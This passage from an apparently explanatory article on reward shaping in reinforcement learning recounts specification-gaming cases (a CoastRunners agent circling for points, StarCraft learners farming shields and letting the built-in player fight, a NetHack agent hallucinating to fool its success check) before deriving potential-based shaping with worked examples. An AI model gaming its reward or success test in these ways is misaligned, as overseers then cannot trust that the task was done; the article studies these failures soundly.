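Ending a run can also be a useful punishment. In *DeepMimic* (2018), a method for training simulated characters to perform physical skills, a run ends if a character's torso or head touches the ground. The character then receives no reward for the remaining time, which discourages falling because it could have earned positive rewards by staying up. Ending the run early also keeps early training from filling up with examples of characters struggling on the ground. If every step carried a penalty, the same rule would encourage a character to fall as soon as possible.

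*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, describes an experiment in which Batra and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to find many different ways of moving. Normally a run would end if the torso dropped too low. Without that rule, the humanoid fell over immediately and learned to push itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground.

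### Rewards that a learner can earn again and again

A reward for any useful event, not just for distance, can cause looping if the learner can repeat the event without getting closer to the goal. Ng and colleagues discuss a soccer robot whose designers rewarded it for touching the ball, since possession is important in soccer. It learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. This anecdote is second-hand and has no figures, but there are better-described cases in games.

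Several of these failures are in the collection by Dharna and colleagues, who chose cases that were surprising. The collection therefore can't show how common they are, but it does show what the designers rewarded and what the learners did.

In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They rewarded it with the game's score, which they assumed would reflect how well it raced. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, which reappear after a while. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

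Dharna and colleagues suggest that the CoastRunners program probably wouldn't have learned to circle if the game's designers had placed the targets differently or left out the lagoon, though their account doesn't include a repair. A designer who checked only the scoring rule could easily have missed the problem, because it also depended on the course layout and the time the targets took to reappear.

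The second case involves small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with a separate learner controlling each unit of an army. Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues wanted the learners to work together to defeat the enemy, and rewarded them for damaging an enemy's health or shield. Some enemies were Protoss, a race whose shields recover over time. Instead of killing these enemies when they could, the learners let the shields recover and then attacked again.

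Suppose, for example, that an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 points of shield. Killing it straight away earns 150, while letting its shield recover fully four times before killing it earns 350. The learners still get the reward for the kill, but later.

The researchers patched this exploit, but the learners then found another. In the first experiments without shaping rewards, the reward rose during training as expected. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the learners had run outside the area in which they controlled their units. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over and fought quite well for them. Removing the shaping reward had removed the incentive to farm shields, but the learners could still collect the reward for winning without learning to fight. The researchers changed the rules at the boundary to stop the built-in player from taking over.

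The third case is NetHack, a game where the player must retrieve an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. Success is too rare to be the only reward, so researchers commonly train programs on the game's score, which includes points for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring programs learned to stay on the early levels and kill monsters instead of going deeper.

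Dharna and colleagues don't report a change to the score after the competition, but they describe a later attempt with a different reward. Klissarov and colleagues used a language model's judgements about what looked like progress to reward a program for exploring. Its task was to find a character called the Oracle, who lives somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. The program succeeded in 40 per cent of its attempts, which was unprecedented. But the researchers found that it was staying on the first level and hunting for a monster called a yellow mold.

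Eating the mold makes the player hallucinate, so every monster on the screen keeps changing its appearance at random. Eventually, a monster next to the program would look like the Oracle, and the environment would record a success. The program was exploiting a flaw in the test for success, so counting successes would not have revealed the problem. Earlier programs hadn't found this exploit, and Klissarov and colleagues suspect that theirs did because the new reward led it to explore more effectively.

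In another case from the collection, Whidden (2024) trained a program to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for seeing screens that differed from those it had seen before. The program quickly left the starting room but then stopped in an area of the first town with moving water, flowers and people, where the animations kept producing screens different enough to earn more rewards. Whidden then raised the amount by which a screen had to differ, and this small change was enough to get the program to explore the rest of the map.

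## Shaping with a potential function

In most of the failures above, a learner collected rewards for guidance and never had to give them back. Ng and colleagues found a kind of shaping reward that the learner always pays back. The designer first chooses a *potential function* Φ, which assigns a number to each state, usually an estimate of how promising the state is. When the learner moves from state s to state s′, it receives

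F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task reward. It gains the potential of the state it enters, discounted by one step, and loses the potential of the state it leaves.

Ng and colleagues proved that adding F to the task reward doesn't change which policies are optimal, meaning which have the highest expected return from every state. This is true even if Φ is a poor guide to the task, and the designer doesn't need to know how the environment responds to actions.

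### The sums in the pit

Let Φ(x) = x/4 at positions 0 to 3, and let Φ be 0 once the run has ended, a condition on which the guarantee depends. With γ = 0.9, the moves have these shaping rewards:

| Move | F |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.2 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.275 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.175 |
| 3 to outside | 0 − 0.75 = −0.75 |

If a robot at position 1 climbs straight out (1, 2, 3, out), its discounted shaping total is

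0.2 + 0.9 × 0.175 − 0.81 × 0.75 = 0.2 + 0.1575 − 0.6075 = −0.25

If it slips back once on the way (1, 2, 1, 2, 3, out), the total is

0.2 − 0.9 × 0.275 + 0.81 × 0.2 + 0.729 × 0.175 − 0.6561 × 0.75

= 0.2 − 0.2475 + 0.162 + 0.1276 − 0.4921 = −0.25

The totals match because the slip has two effects that cancel. Going up to position 2 and back adds −0.0475 to the robot's total. It also delays the rest of the trip by two steps, so the −0.25 still to come counts for only −0.2025.

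The task reward alone therefore determines which route is better. It gives a return of 0.81 on the direct route and 0.656 on the detour. Shaping lowers both returns by 0.25, to 0.56 and 0.406, so the direct route is still better by 0.154.

Hovering at the rim doesn't benefit the robot either. A robot that climbs from position 1 to the rim and stays there loses 0.075 at every further step, which brings its shaping total to −0.25 as well. It never receives the task reward, so its return is −0.25, compared with 0.56 for leaving.

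### Two proofs

The first proof adds up the shaping rewards over a whole run. For a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens between every bracket and the next. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps, only the two ends remain:

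γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run has ended, Φ(s_T) is 0. If the run never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards 0, so the first term vanishes as long as Φ is bounded. In both cases the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the run started. Shaping lowers every policy's expected return from that state by the same amount, so the policies keep their order.

The name "potential" comes from physics, where a climber's gain in potential energy depends on where the climb starts and ends but not on the path. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) works out this analogy in full, treating potential-based shaping as a gradient.

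The second proof, which Ng and colleagues used, looks at single decisions. Let Q*(s, a) be the return the learner can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. These *action values* satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

where E averages over the possible next states s′, and max picks the best next action a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, also add γΦ(s′) and take it away again, inside the max:

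Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The terms after R are the shaping reward F, followed by the best next action value minus the next state's potential. So Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) satisfies the Bellman equation for the reward R + F. When γ is below 1, that equation has only one bounded solution, which must therefore be the optimal action values of the shaped task.

All the actions in a state lose the same Φ(s), so the best one stays the best. At position 2 of the pit, where Φ is 0.5, the values are:

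| Action at position 2 | Task reward only | With shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Stay | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Drop back | 0.729 | 0.229 |

Ng and colleagues point out that the same subtraction works for any policy, not only an optimal one. If a policy's return is 0.01 below the best without shaping, it is also 0.01 below the best with shaping. This matters because training usually ends with a policy that is good but not perfect.

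### What the converse says

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse for added rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. If no potential function produces such a reward, then it does harm in some environment with some task reward. According to *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection that restates the theorem, no policy in that case is optimal both with and without the added reward. A designer who knows nothing about the environment's dynamics therefore has to use a potential function to guarantee that an added reward of this kind is safe.

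This follows from a proof by Jenner and colleagues that if an added reward has the same total over every endless run from a given state, some potential function produces it. So if an added reward isn't potential-based, there must be two runs that start in the same state and have different totals. If a learner has to choose between those two runs, and the task reward slightly favours the one with the smaller added total, the added reward reverses the choice.

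The previous section's reward of 0.25 for each outward step, with nothing for a step back, is an example. With γ = 0.9 and a task reward of 1, leaving was only slightly better than rocking between positions 2 and 3 forever. If the task reward were below about 0.93, rocking would be better.

Even with the converse, an added reward that doesn't come from a potential function can still be harmless in some environments, as the outward reward is in the pit with γ = 0.9 and a task reward of 1. The converse also covers only rewards that are added to the task reward. A designer can always multiply the whole reward by a positive constant, for example, without changing which policies are optimal.

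A designer who knows the dynamics can change the reward in further ways. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes one that moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. If an attempt to climb succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the designer can add 1 to the reward for success and subtract 4 from the reward for failure, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. But if the true success rate is 50 per cent, this change lowers the average reward per attempt by 1.5, and the robot may learn not to climb.

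A designer often knows something about the dynamics without knowing them exactly. In a grid world, for example, the designer may know that the learner can only move between neighbouring squares, but not where the walls are. The original proof of the converse assumes that any state might lead to any other, so it left open whether partial knowledge would make other added rewards safe. Jenner and colleagues showed that it often doesn't. Bounded potential-based shaping is still the only added reward that is safe in every environment that fits what the designer knows, provided that wherever two next states are possible, the environment might let the learner choose between them.

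The converse also doesn't cover rewards that depend on more than one step. Bahrpeyma reviews a method called Generalized Reward Matching, which gives the learner bonuses for exploring and subtracts all of them by the end of the run. This preserves the optimal policies under certain conditions.

### Turning a distance into a potential

The pit has two obvious distance-based potentials: the height above the bottom, x/4, and the negative of the remaining distance, x/4 − 1. When used as position rewards, the first led the robot to hover and the second led it to take the drop. The table shows the returns from the bottom when the designer uses these functions as potentials instead, with a task reward of 1, γ = 0.9 and the drop available.

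| Policy | Φ = x/4 | Φ = x/4 − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Climb out | 0.73 | 1.73 |
| Climb to the rim and stay | 0 | 1 |
| Stay at the bottom | 0 | 1 |
| Take the drop | 0 | 1 |

Climbing out is now best in both columns, by the same margin.

The shaping reward for a single step can still look wrong. With Φ = x/4 − 1, a robot that stays at the bottom earns 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1 at every step, apparently for doing nothing. Over an endless run, these rewards add up to a discounted total of 1, but every other policy collects the same total.

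With a positive potential, a small step forward can earn a negative shaping reward. If the pit is divided into 100 positions with Φ = x/100, climbing from 75 to 76 earns 0.9 × 0.76 − 0.75 = −0.066. Staying at 75 earns −0.075 and dropping back to 74 earns −0.084, so climbing still earns the most, but all three rewards are negative. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that continuous potentials can't avoid rewards with the wrong sign in general. Positive potentials penalise some small improvements, and negative ones reward some small setbacks. The shaping doesn't change the optimal policy, but it can hinder early learning.

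The most informative potential is the optimal return from each state, V*(s). In the pit, V* is 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 at positions 0 to 3. With Φ = V*, a robot at position 2 earns 0 for climbing, −0.09 for staying and −0.171 for dropping back, so the reward for a single step identifies the best action. A designer who knew V* would have little need to train the robot, but Ng and colleagues suggest that a rough estimate of V* makes a good potential. A distance can provide that estimate.

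### The grid-world experiments

Ng and colleagues tested this in a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The learner chooses one of four directions and moves that way 80 per cent of the time. Otherwise it moves in a random direction. Each step gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, so V* is minus the expected number of steps to the goal.

To estimate it, they used the Manhattan distance, which counts the horizontal and vertical moves between two squares. From most squares, an attempt to move towards the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress, which gives

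Φ₀ = −(Manhattan distance to the goal)/0.8

On a 10 by 10 grid, the start is 18 moves from the goal, so Φ₀ at the start is −22.5. A step one square closer to the goal earns 1.25 in shaping, or 0.25 in total after adding the −1 reward for each step. A step one square farther away earns −2.25 in total. Away from the walls, trying to move closer earns about 0 on average and trying to move farther away earns about −2, whereas without shaping both earn −1.

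A second version of the task adds four numbered flags, which the learner has to pick up in order before it goes to the goal. Straight-line distance to the goal would be a poor guide here, so the potential counts subgoals:

Φ₀ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5

Here n is the number of flags collected so far and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. The 5 is the number of subgoals (four flags and the goal), and the 0.5 comes from assuming that the learner is halfway to the next one. If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. The learner keeps its flags, so it can't earn that 8 twice for the same flag. If a learner can lose a subgoal, as the soccer robot could lose the ball, the loss lowers the potential and the learner gets a negative shaping reward.

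The experiments compared learning without shaping to learning with Φ₀, and also tested half of Φ₀ in the plain grid and a more finely tuned estimate in the flag task. Ng and colleagues conclude that distance and subgoal potentials can bring "substantial reductions in learning time". The tasks were small and the potentials were close to the true values, so the results show that a good guess helps but not how good it has to be. Similarly, *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) notes that the 1999 experiments showed faster learning but largely left open which shaping rewards speed learning up and which slow it down.

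Laud and DeJong's own answer is the *reward horizon*, roughly the number of decisions a learner makes before it gets accurate feedback on the first of them. In *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Laud tested this idea on a 100 by 100 version of the grid with a larger reward at the goal. He divided the grid into bands by distance from the start and gave the learner accurate potentials only at the band edges and the goal. Every move brought accurate feedback when the bands were one step wide, but the learner had to cross a whole band first when they were wider.

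Learning slowed steadily as the bands widened from one step to ten, and generally kept slowing as they widened further. At 198 steps, the full distance between the corners, the shaped learner did hardly better than an unshaped one. All these potentials preserved the optimal policy, so that guarantee does not determine how long learning takes. Laud took the accurate potentials from the task's true values, so the results are good evidence about the effect of delay, but not about how well roughly guessed potentials work.

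### Shaping as a first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for some learners the shaping reward isn't needed at all. The result concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. After every step, it moves the entry for the action it took part of the way towards

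reward + γ × (the highest estimate in the next state)

Wiewiora compared two such learners. One receives the task reward plus shaping rewards from Φ. The other receives only the task reward, but its table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. Wiewiora proved that if both go through the same experiences, every update changes their tables by the same amount.

In the pit example, suppose the shaped learner's table starts at 0, so the other learner's starts at x/4. Both climb from position 1 to position 2. The shaped learner receives 0.2 and expected 0, so its error is 0.2. The other receives nothing, but it has moved from a position it valued at 0.25 to one it values at 0.5, so its error is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.2. If each learner corrects half its error, the entries for that climb become 0.1 and 0.35. They still differ by 0.25, which is Φ at position 1, and the same argument applies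 to the next step.

The two learners also behave alike if they choose actions by comparing the values within a state, because adding the same number to every value leaves the differences between them unchanged. This covers always taking the action with the highest value, doing so with occasional random moves, and the common "softmax" rule, which makes actions with higher values more likely to be chosen. Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa and other learning methods of the same family. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming it holds for neural networks, or for learners that respond to the absolute size of the values.

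Where the equivalence holds, potential-based shaping provides a first guess at the values of states and leaves the learner's aim unchanged. The designer fills in the table of values before training, and experience then corrects it. If Φ is highest at the bottom of the pit, the robot starts out preferring the bottom and has to unlearn that preference, but with enough exploration it still learns to leave. A position reward for being at the bottom would not fade as the robot learned. Wiewiora therefore advises designers of tasks with discrete states to set the starting values and leave the rewards alone. Shaping may still be useful when the states are continuous.

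Wiewiora notes that if the values start too low, a learner may need time that grows exponentially with the size of the task just to find the goal once. Even a perfect potential doesn't guarantee fast learning, because its effect depends on the table's starting values. Müller and Kudenko used V* as the potential in a 25 by 25 grid and varied only those starting values. With every entry starting at 0, the learner found a good route quickly but took much longer to become reliable. With every entry starting at 1 or at −1, it hadn't settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps.

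With V* as the potential, the best action in each state earns exactly 0 and every other action earns less. A learner whose value estimates start at 1 gets less than it predicted from every action, so it has to try them all, possibly many times, to find the best one. If the estimates start at −1, a poor action may earn more than predicted, and the learner may then keep choosing it over actions it hasn't tried. If they start at exactly 0, untried actions tie with the best one, which explains the slow finish. Lowering the starting values to −0.01 fixed that.

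## Where the potential-based guarantee stops

The guarantee that shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged depends on details that are easy to get wrong, especially the discount factor in γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). A designer who wants to reward progress may write Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead, and the guarantee then fails if the learner discounts its return.

### Leaving out the discount

The two formulas differ by a position reward:

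Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is the correct shaping reward, which adds up to −Φ(s₀) over an endless run whatever the learner does. With the rest included, the total is

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The designer meant to reward the change in Φ, but the learner now gets more reward by reaching states with high Φ and staying there.

In the pit, with Φ = x/4 and γ = 0.9, this extra position reward is a tenth of Φ. A robot that stays at the rim forever collects 0.75 from it, compared with 7.5 from the full position reward. If the robot can step out without risk, it still does better by leaving. The mistake matters more when the last step is risky.

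Suppose the robot has to jump from the rim, and the jump succeeds 5 per cent of the time. Otherwise the robot falls to the bottom. With the undiscounted difference, a successful jump earns 1 for the task and 0.25 for progress. A fall loses 0.75. The robot earns 0.25 for each of the three steps back up, but those rewards come later, so they are worth only 0.61 at the time of the jump. A failed attempt therefore costs 0.14 overall. Trying once, and then staying at the rim after any fall, is worth about

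0.05 × 1.25 − 0.95 × 0.14 = −0.07

Staying at the rim from the start is worth 0, so the robot never jumps. It would jump only if the chance of success were above about 10 per cent. Under the task reward alone, one attempt is worth 0.05 and staying is worth 0, so jumping is better at any chance of success above zero.

With the correct formula, and Φ = 0 once the run has ended, staying is worth −0.75 and trying once is worth −0.70, so the gap is again 0.05. The formula penalizes the robot for waiting as well as for falling. The penalty for standing at the rim for four steps is 0.258, the same as for falling and climbing back.

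A discount factor closer to 1 makes the mistake less harmful in the pit. At γ = 0.99, the robot starts jumping once the chance of success exceeds about 1.2 per cent. But on a real robot, recovering from a failure can take far more than four steps. At γ = 0.98, progress regained 50 steps later counts for only 36 per cent of what the robot lost.

### Robot arms that stopped short

*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested the difference on real robot arms. Its potential, Φ, is a learned progress score between 0 and 1. A vision-language model estimates how much closer a movement has brought the arm to finishing, using camera images from before and after the movement and images of the start and the goal. The model was trained on about 3,400 hours of video of robots, simulations and human hands, and needed one demonstration to adapt to each new task. The arm received γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)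 plus a reward of 1 for completing the task, with γ = 0.98.

There were eight tasks:

- fitting a square block onto four pegs
- placing a toy on a gasket
- inserting a battery and switching on a circuit
- putting two flowers in a vase
- folding a towel
- stacking three blocks
- capping a pen
- zipping up a bag

The arms succeeded 95.2 per cent of the time across the eight tasks, compared with 68.0 per cent when learning from a completion reward alone and 9.8 per cent when copying 50 demonstrations. The advantage over the completion reward was much smaller on ten simulated tasks, where the success rates were 81.0 and 79.9 per cent, although learning took fewer attempts than with the completion reward.

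On three of the real tasks, Tan and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. The full method succeeded 85.0 per cent of the time. Without the correct shaping formula, success fell to 41.3 per cent, because the arms reached "good-enough" states and stayed there. No other removal lowered success by more than 22.5 percentage points.

The jump example predicts this, since fitting a block onto pegs or a cap onto a pen can fail at the last moment and undo earlier progress. However, the paper doesn't name the three tasks or give the number of trials behind these percentages. (A separate test with new objects, layouts and backgrounds used 20 trials per condition.) The paper also introduces the faulty reward as the progress difference alone, and doesn't say whether the stalled arms could still earn the reward of 1 for completion. If they couldn't, the missing discount may explain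 only part of the drop.

Even in the correct version, the program counted a task as complete when the progress score reached 0.95, so that a person didn't have to watch every attempt. The guarantee therefore preserves the policies that are best at reaching that score, which may not be the ones best at finishing the task. If the model gives a high enough score to an unfinished task, the arm still earns the full completion reward. Tan and colleagues offer an optional safeguard in which the program estimates progress from both the start and the goal, and barely changes the score when the two estimates disagree.

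### How a run ends

In a run that ends after T steps, the shaping total still includes γᵀΦ(s_T), which depends on where and when the learner stopped. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) credits the standard fix to Marek Grześ, who in 2017 proposed setting the potential to 0 at the last step of every run.

Without this repair, even a potential that carries no information can change the best policy. Suppose the designer sets Φ = 10 everywhere in the pit, and the robot can end the run by climbing out or by taking the drop at the bottom. The table shows returns from the bottom, with a task reward of 1 and γ = 0.9.

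| Policy | Φ = 10 everywhere, including after the end | Φ = 10 during the run, 0 after the end |
|---|---|---|
| Climb out | −2.71 | −9.27 |
| Take the drop | −1 | −10 |
| Stay at the bottom | −10 | −10 |

In the first column, every step gives a reward of −1, so the robot prefers the quicker ending. In the second, the final step subtracts the remaining potential, and climbing out has the highest return, by 0.73, the discounted task reward.

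The repair can initially make success look worse than staying put. If Φ equals the position number, the rim has a potential of 3, so stepping out earns 1 − 3 = −2, while staying at the rim earns −0.3 a step. Leaving is still better, because staying forever earns a discounted total of −3. But the first time a learner escapes, it receives only a large penalty. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* avoids this by keeping the potential below 0.9 when success earns 1.

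The right treatment of a time limit depends on what the limit is for. Suppose the limit is part of the task, and the robot is at the rim with one step left and a 5 per cent chance of jumping out. It should jump, because failing is no worse than staying. If the designer sets Φ to 0 only for positions outside the pit, staying earns 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.75 = −0.075 and jumping earns −0.70 on average, so the robot stays. If Φ is also 0 everywhere once time runs out, staying earns −0.75 and jumping is better by 0.05. This second choice makes the potential depend on the time left, so the learner needs the time as an input, as the ANYmal robot did.

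Other time limits exist only to keep training runs short. The task would have continued, so the learner should keep the potential of the last state and add its own estimate of the return from there. In the original pit, where the robot can simply step out, suppose it climbs from position 2 to the rim just as training stops. It earns 0.175 in shaping, and the rim is worth another 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, so the total is 0.4, the same as without the interruption. If the program set Φ to 0 at the cut-off but still added the estimate, the total would be −0.275, and climbing would look like a mistake.

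### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as training goes on. According to Bahrpeyma, Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this can preserve the optimal policies if the shaping reward is

γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

where each potential is the one in force when the learner reached that state. The learner then pays back exactly what it received.

Suppose a robot reaches the rim when its potential is 0.75, and the designer then raises that potential to 1. If the robot stays for another step, it should receive 0.9 × 1 − 0.75 = 0.15. A program that uses the new potential for both terms gives it 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. The program subtracts 0.25 more than the potential it credited when the robot arrived, only because the robot was at the rim when the designer made the change.

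Many learners also store old steps and learn from them repeatedly. Bahrpeyma points out that updating only the arrival potential of a stored step breaks the cancellation. Recomputing both potentials from the latest version gives ordinary potential-based shaping for that version, and the vision-model method does this each time it retrains its potential. The shaped reward then changes slightly with each version. The optimal policies stay the same, but the values the learner is estimating keep changing, and the theorem doesn't show that learning will remain stable.

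A method that Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2015 lost the guarantee in a less obvious way. It turned any advice, such as "reward moves to the right or down", into a changing potential, which the program learned from the advice while it was learning the task. The potential depended on the action as well as the state, so two actions in the same state could have different potentials, and subtracting them could change which action looked best. The researchers argued that starting every potential at 0 would prevent this.

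*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that the guarantee does not hold for an earlier method of turning arbitrary advice into potentials. The potentials move away from 0 during training, so later decisions can still go wrong. The original experiments, on a grid and a pole-balancing task, had used only good advice. Behboudian and colleagues reproduced the speed-up from good advice, but also showed that advice could permanently leave the learner with a worse policy. When they corrected the formula, good advice no longer made learning faster.

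Their replacement makes the learner favour the advised actions at first, then gradually reduces that influence to zero, so that by the end of training the learner follows the task reward alone. The designer still has to decide how quickly to withdraw the advice, because it helps little if withdrawn too soon, and bad advice delays learning if withdrawn too late.

### Bonuses that depend on history

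Exploration bonuses reward a learner for reaching unfamiliar states. They depend on where the learner has already been, so they don't fit a potential defined only on the current state. Forbes and colleagues studied them in DoorKey, a small grid world where the learner must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The learner earned a reward of 1 at the goal and a bonus of α/n on its nth visit to a square during a run, with visits counted separately when it was carrying the key.

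With this bonus, a learner can earn more by delaying the goal. If γ = 0.995, delaying the goal reward by one step reduces its value by about 0.005. If α = 0.025, the bonuses for the first four visits to a square are 0.025, 0.0125, 0.0083 and 0.00625, each larger than that loss. Turning left and right on the spot counts as visiting the same square again.

Generalized Reward Matching, their fix, later subtracts every bonus from the learner's reward. If it subtracts a bonus k steps later, it first divides the bonus by γᵏ to offset discounting. With γ = 0.9, for a bonus of 0.1, it subtracts about 0.123 two steps later, which discounts back to 0.1 at the time of the bonus. Forbes and colleagues proved that this preserves the optimal policies, provided that neither the bonus nor the timing of its subtraction depends on future actions. This condition rules out, for example, bonuses for keeping many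 future options open.

The bonus works even though later penalties cancel it in full, because it arrives at once and an untrained learner follows it before learning about the penalties. The table shows results for α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995. Runs stopped after 640 steps if the learner hadn't reached the goal.

| Bonus | Steps to the goal after training | Training steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Did not learn | – |
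| Ordinary bonus | 62.0 | 6.07 million |
| Repaid at the end of the run | Did not learn | – |
| Repaid at the end, after subtracting the average bonus | 51.2 | 1.26 million |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 37.6 | 1.18 million |
| Repaid after 1 step | 35.7 | 5.86 million |

With the ordinary bonus, the learner learned a slow route, as the calculation suggests. But the versions that subtract the bonus back out also differ widely, although they all have the same optimal policies. Subtracting the whole bonus at the end puts a large penalty on the last step, so the learner may assign low values to states near the end of a run, including the goal. Subtracting the average bonus at each step keeps the final penalty small.

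Each figure appears to come from a single training run, so small differences mean little. With α = 0.02, the version that cancelled the shaping reward after one step didn't learn at all, while the version that cancelled it after ten steps did about as well as before. A ten-step delay gave the most reliable results in this grid, but there is no general reason to expect the same elsewhere.

### The same optimum, but different learning

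Laud's grid experiments showed that potentials with the same optimal policies can lead to very different learning times. Laud and DeJong also proved that the experience needed by a simple algorithm of their own can grow exponentially with the reward horizon but doesn't depend on the total number of states. A potential can therefore greatly shorten training if it provides accurate feedback earlier, or greatly lengthen it if the feedback is misleading.

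Even an accurate distance can give feedback that is hard to use. With a negative distance as the potential, the pit robot earned a small reward for doing nothing, and at longer distances that reward can obscure the guidance. Ten metres from the goal with γ = 0.99, a robot earns 0.1 for standing still, 0.1099 for moving a centimetre closer and 0.0901 for moving a centimetre away. Moving changes the reward by only about a tenth, which random variation can easily hide, and a learner that starts out expecting 0 may settle on whichever action it tries first.

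Learners that add up rewards over several steps can lose the guidance in another way, because the potentials in between cancel. In the pit, climbing from position 2 earns 0.45 more in shaping than dropping back, but that difference is gone by the end of the run. A method that compares only the totals of whole runs from the same starting point, as some language-model training does, gets no guidance from potential-based shaping.

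These practical problems can matter more than the guarantee. In 2023, Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a simulated humanoid to run and turn at commanded speeds. They added rewards for an upright torso, a torso height of 0.6 metres and well-aligned legs. One version received these rewards directly at every step, and another received them as potentials. The discounted formula made training unstable, so the researchers used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead and accepted losing the guarantee.

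Omitting the discount, which apparently stalled the robot arms, therefore helped here. The two results are compatible because the error is much smaller in the running task. At γ = 0.99, it adds a position reward of one hundredth of the potential. For the upright torso, that is at most 0.01 a step, while matching the commanded speed earned up to 10. Running also has no risky final step that the robot could avoid by waiting.

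Over ten training runs for each version, the potentials made learning only slightly faster. Their main advantage was easier tuning. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each posture reward from a tenth to ten times its original value, the direct rewards could seriously harm the running. A strong reward for staying upright was especially damaging, because a runner's torso naturally leans and sways. Changing the weights affected the potential versions much less. With the original weights, the torso's average height was 0.596 metres under the direct rewards, almost exactly the designers' target, and 0.639 under the potentials. The theorem can't fully explain this tolerance, since the experiment broke one of its conditions, but the leftover position reward was probably too small to do much harm.

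More recent work tries to learn the potential automatically. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* has small vision-language models compare pictures, as RL-VLM-F does, but builds a potential from the answers. Over five training runs per task, learning was faster than with the success reward alone on all seven simulated robot-arm tasks, though only slightly on two. On those two, opening a drawer and opening a door, the model chose correctly 48 and 49 per cent of the time, no better than always picking the same image. Adding the learned score directly to the reward, instead of using it as a potential, interfered with learning a good policy on three tasks.

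They also tested how learning changed as the potential became less accurate. For the door task, they replaced the vision model with labels of a chosen accuracy and trained 20 learners at each level. Learning became clearly faster once 60 per cent of the labels were right. Below 50 per cent, the learners tended to start more slowly than those without shaping. Even with every label wrong, the shaped learners eventually learned to open the door and overtook the unshaped ones. The experimenters suggest that the misleading potential still made the arm explore more. If so, some of the gain from a weak vision model may also come from extra exploration rather than from correct labels.

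A potential learned from recordings can also be wrong because the recorded robot used information that the learner doesn't have. Suppose a robot with a good camera jumps from the rim only when the ground is firm, and nearly always succeeds. A second robot, which has no camera, learns from recordings that don't show how firm the ground was, so jumping looks safe to it. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, demonstrate this problem in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The recorded robot could sense the angle of its thigh joint, but the learner couldn't. Learning without that sensor reached less than half the performance of learning with it, and a potential learned from the recordings by a standard method didn't close the gap.

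To fix this, they estimate the highest return possible from each state. The program uses the recorded results for actions in the recordings and assumes the best possible outcome for all other actions, because the recordings can't rule that out. Juliani and colleagues prove that the exact calculation never underestimates the optimal return, and report that the resulting potentials consistently beat both unshaped learning and potentials that ignore the missing information. In practice they had to approximate, for example by averaging over the recorded actions instead of searching for the best one, so the potential may sometimes be too low.

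## When a shorter distance does not mean progress

A robot that stays at the rim of the pit is following the best policy under its reward. A reward can also fail even when its best policy is the intended one, because the learner would have to move away from the goal before reaching it, and every small step away reduces the learner's reward.

### A wall in the way

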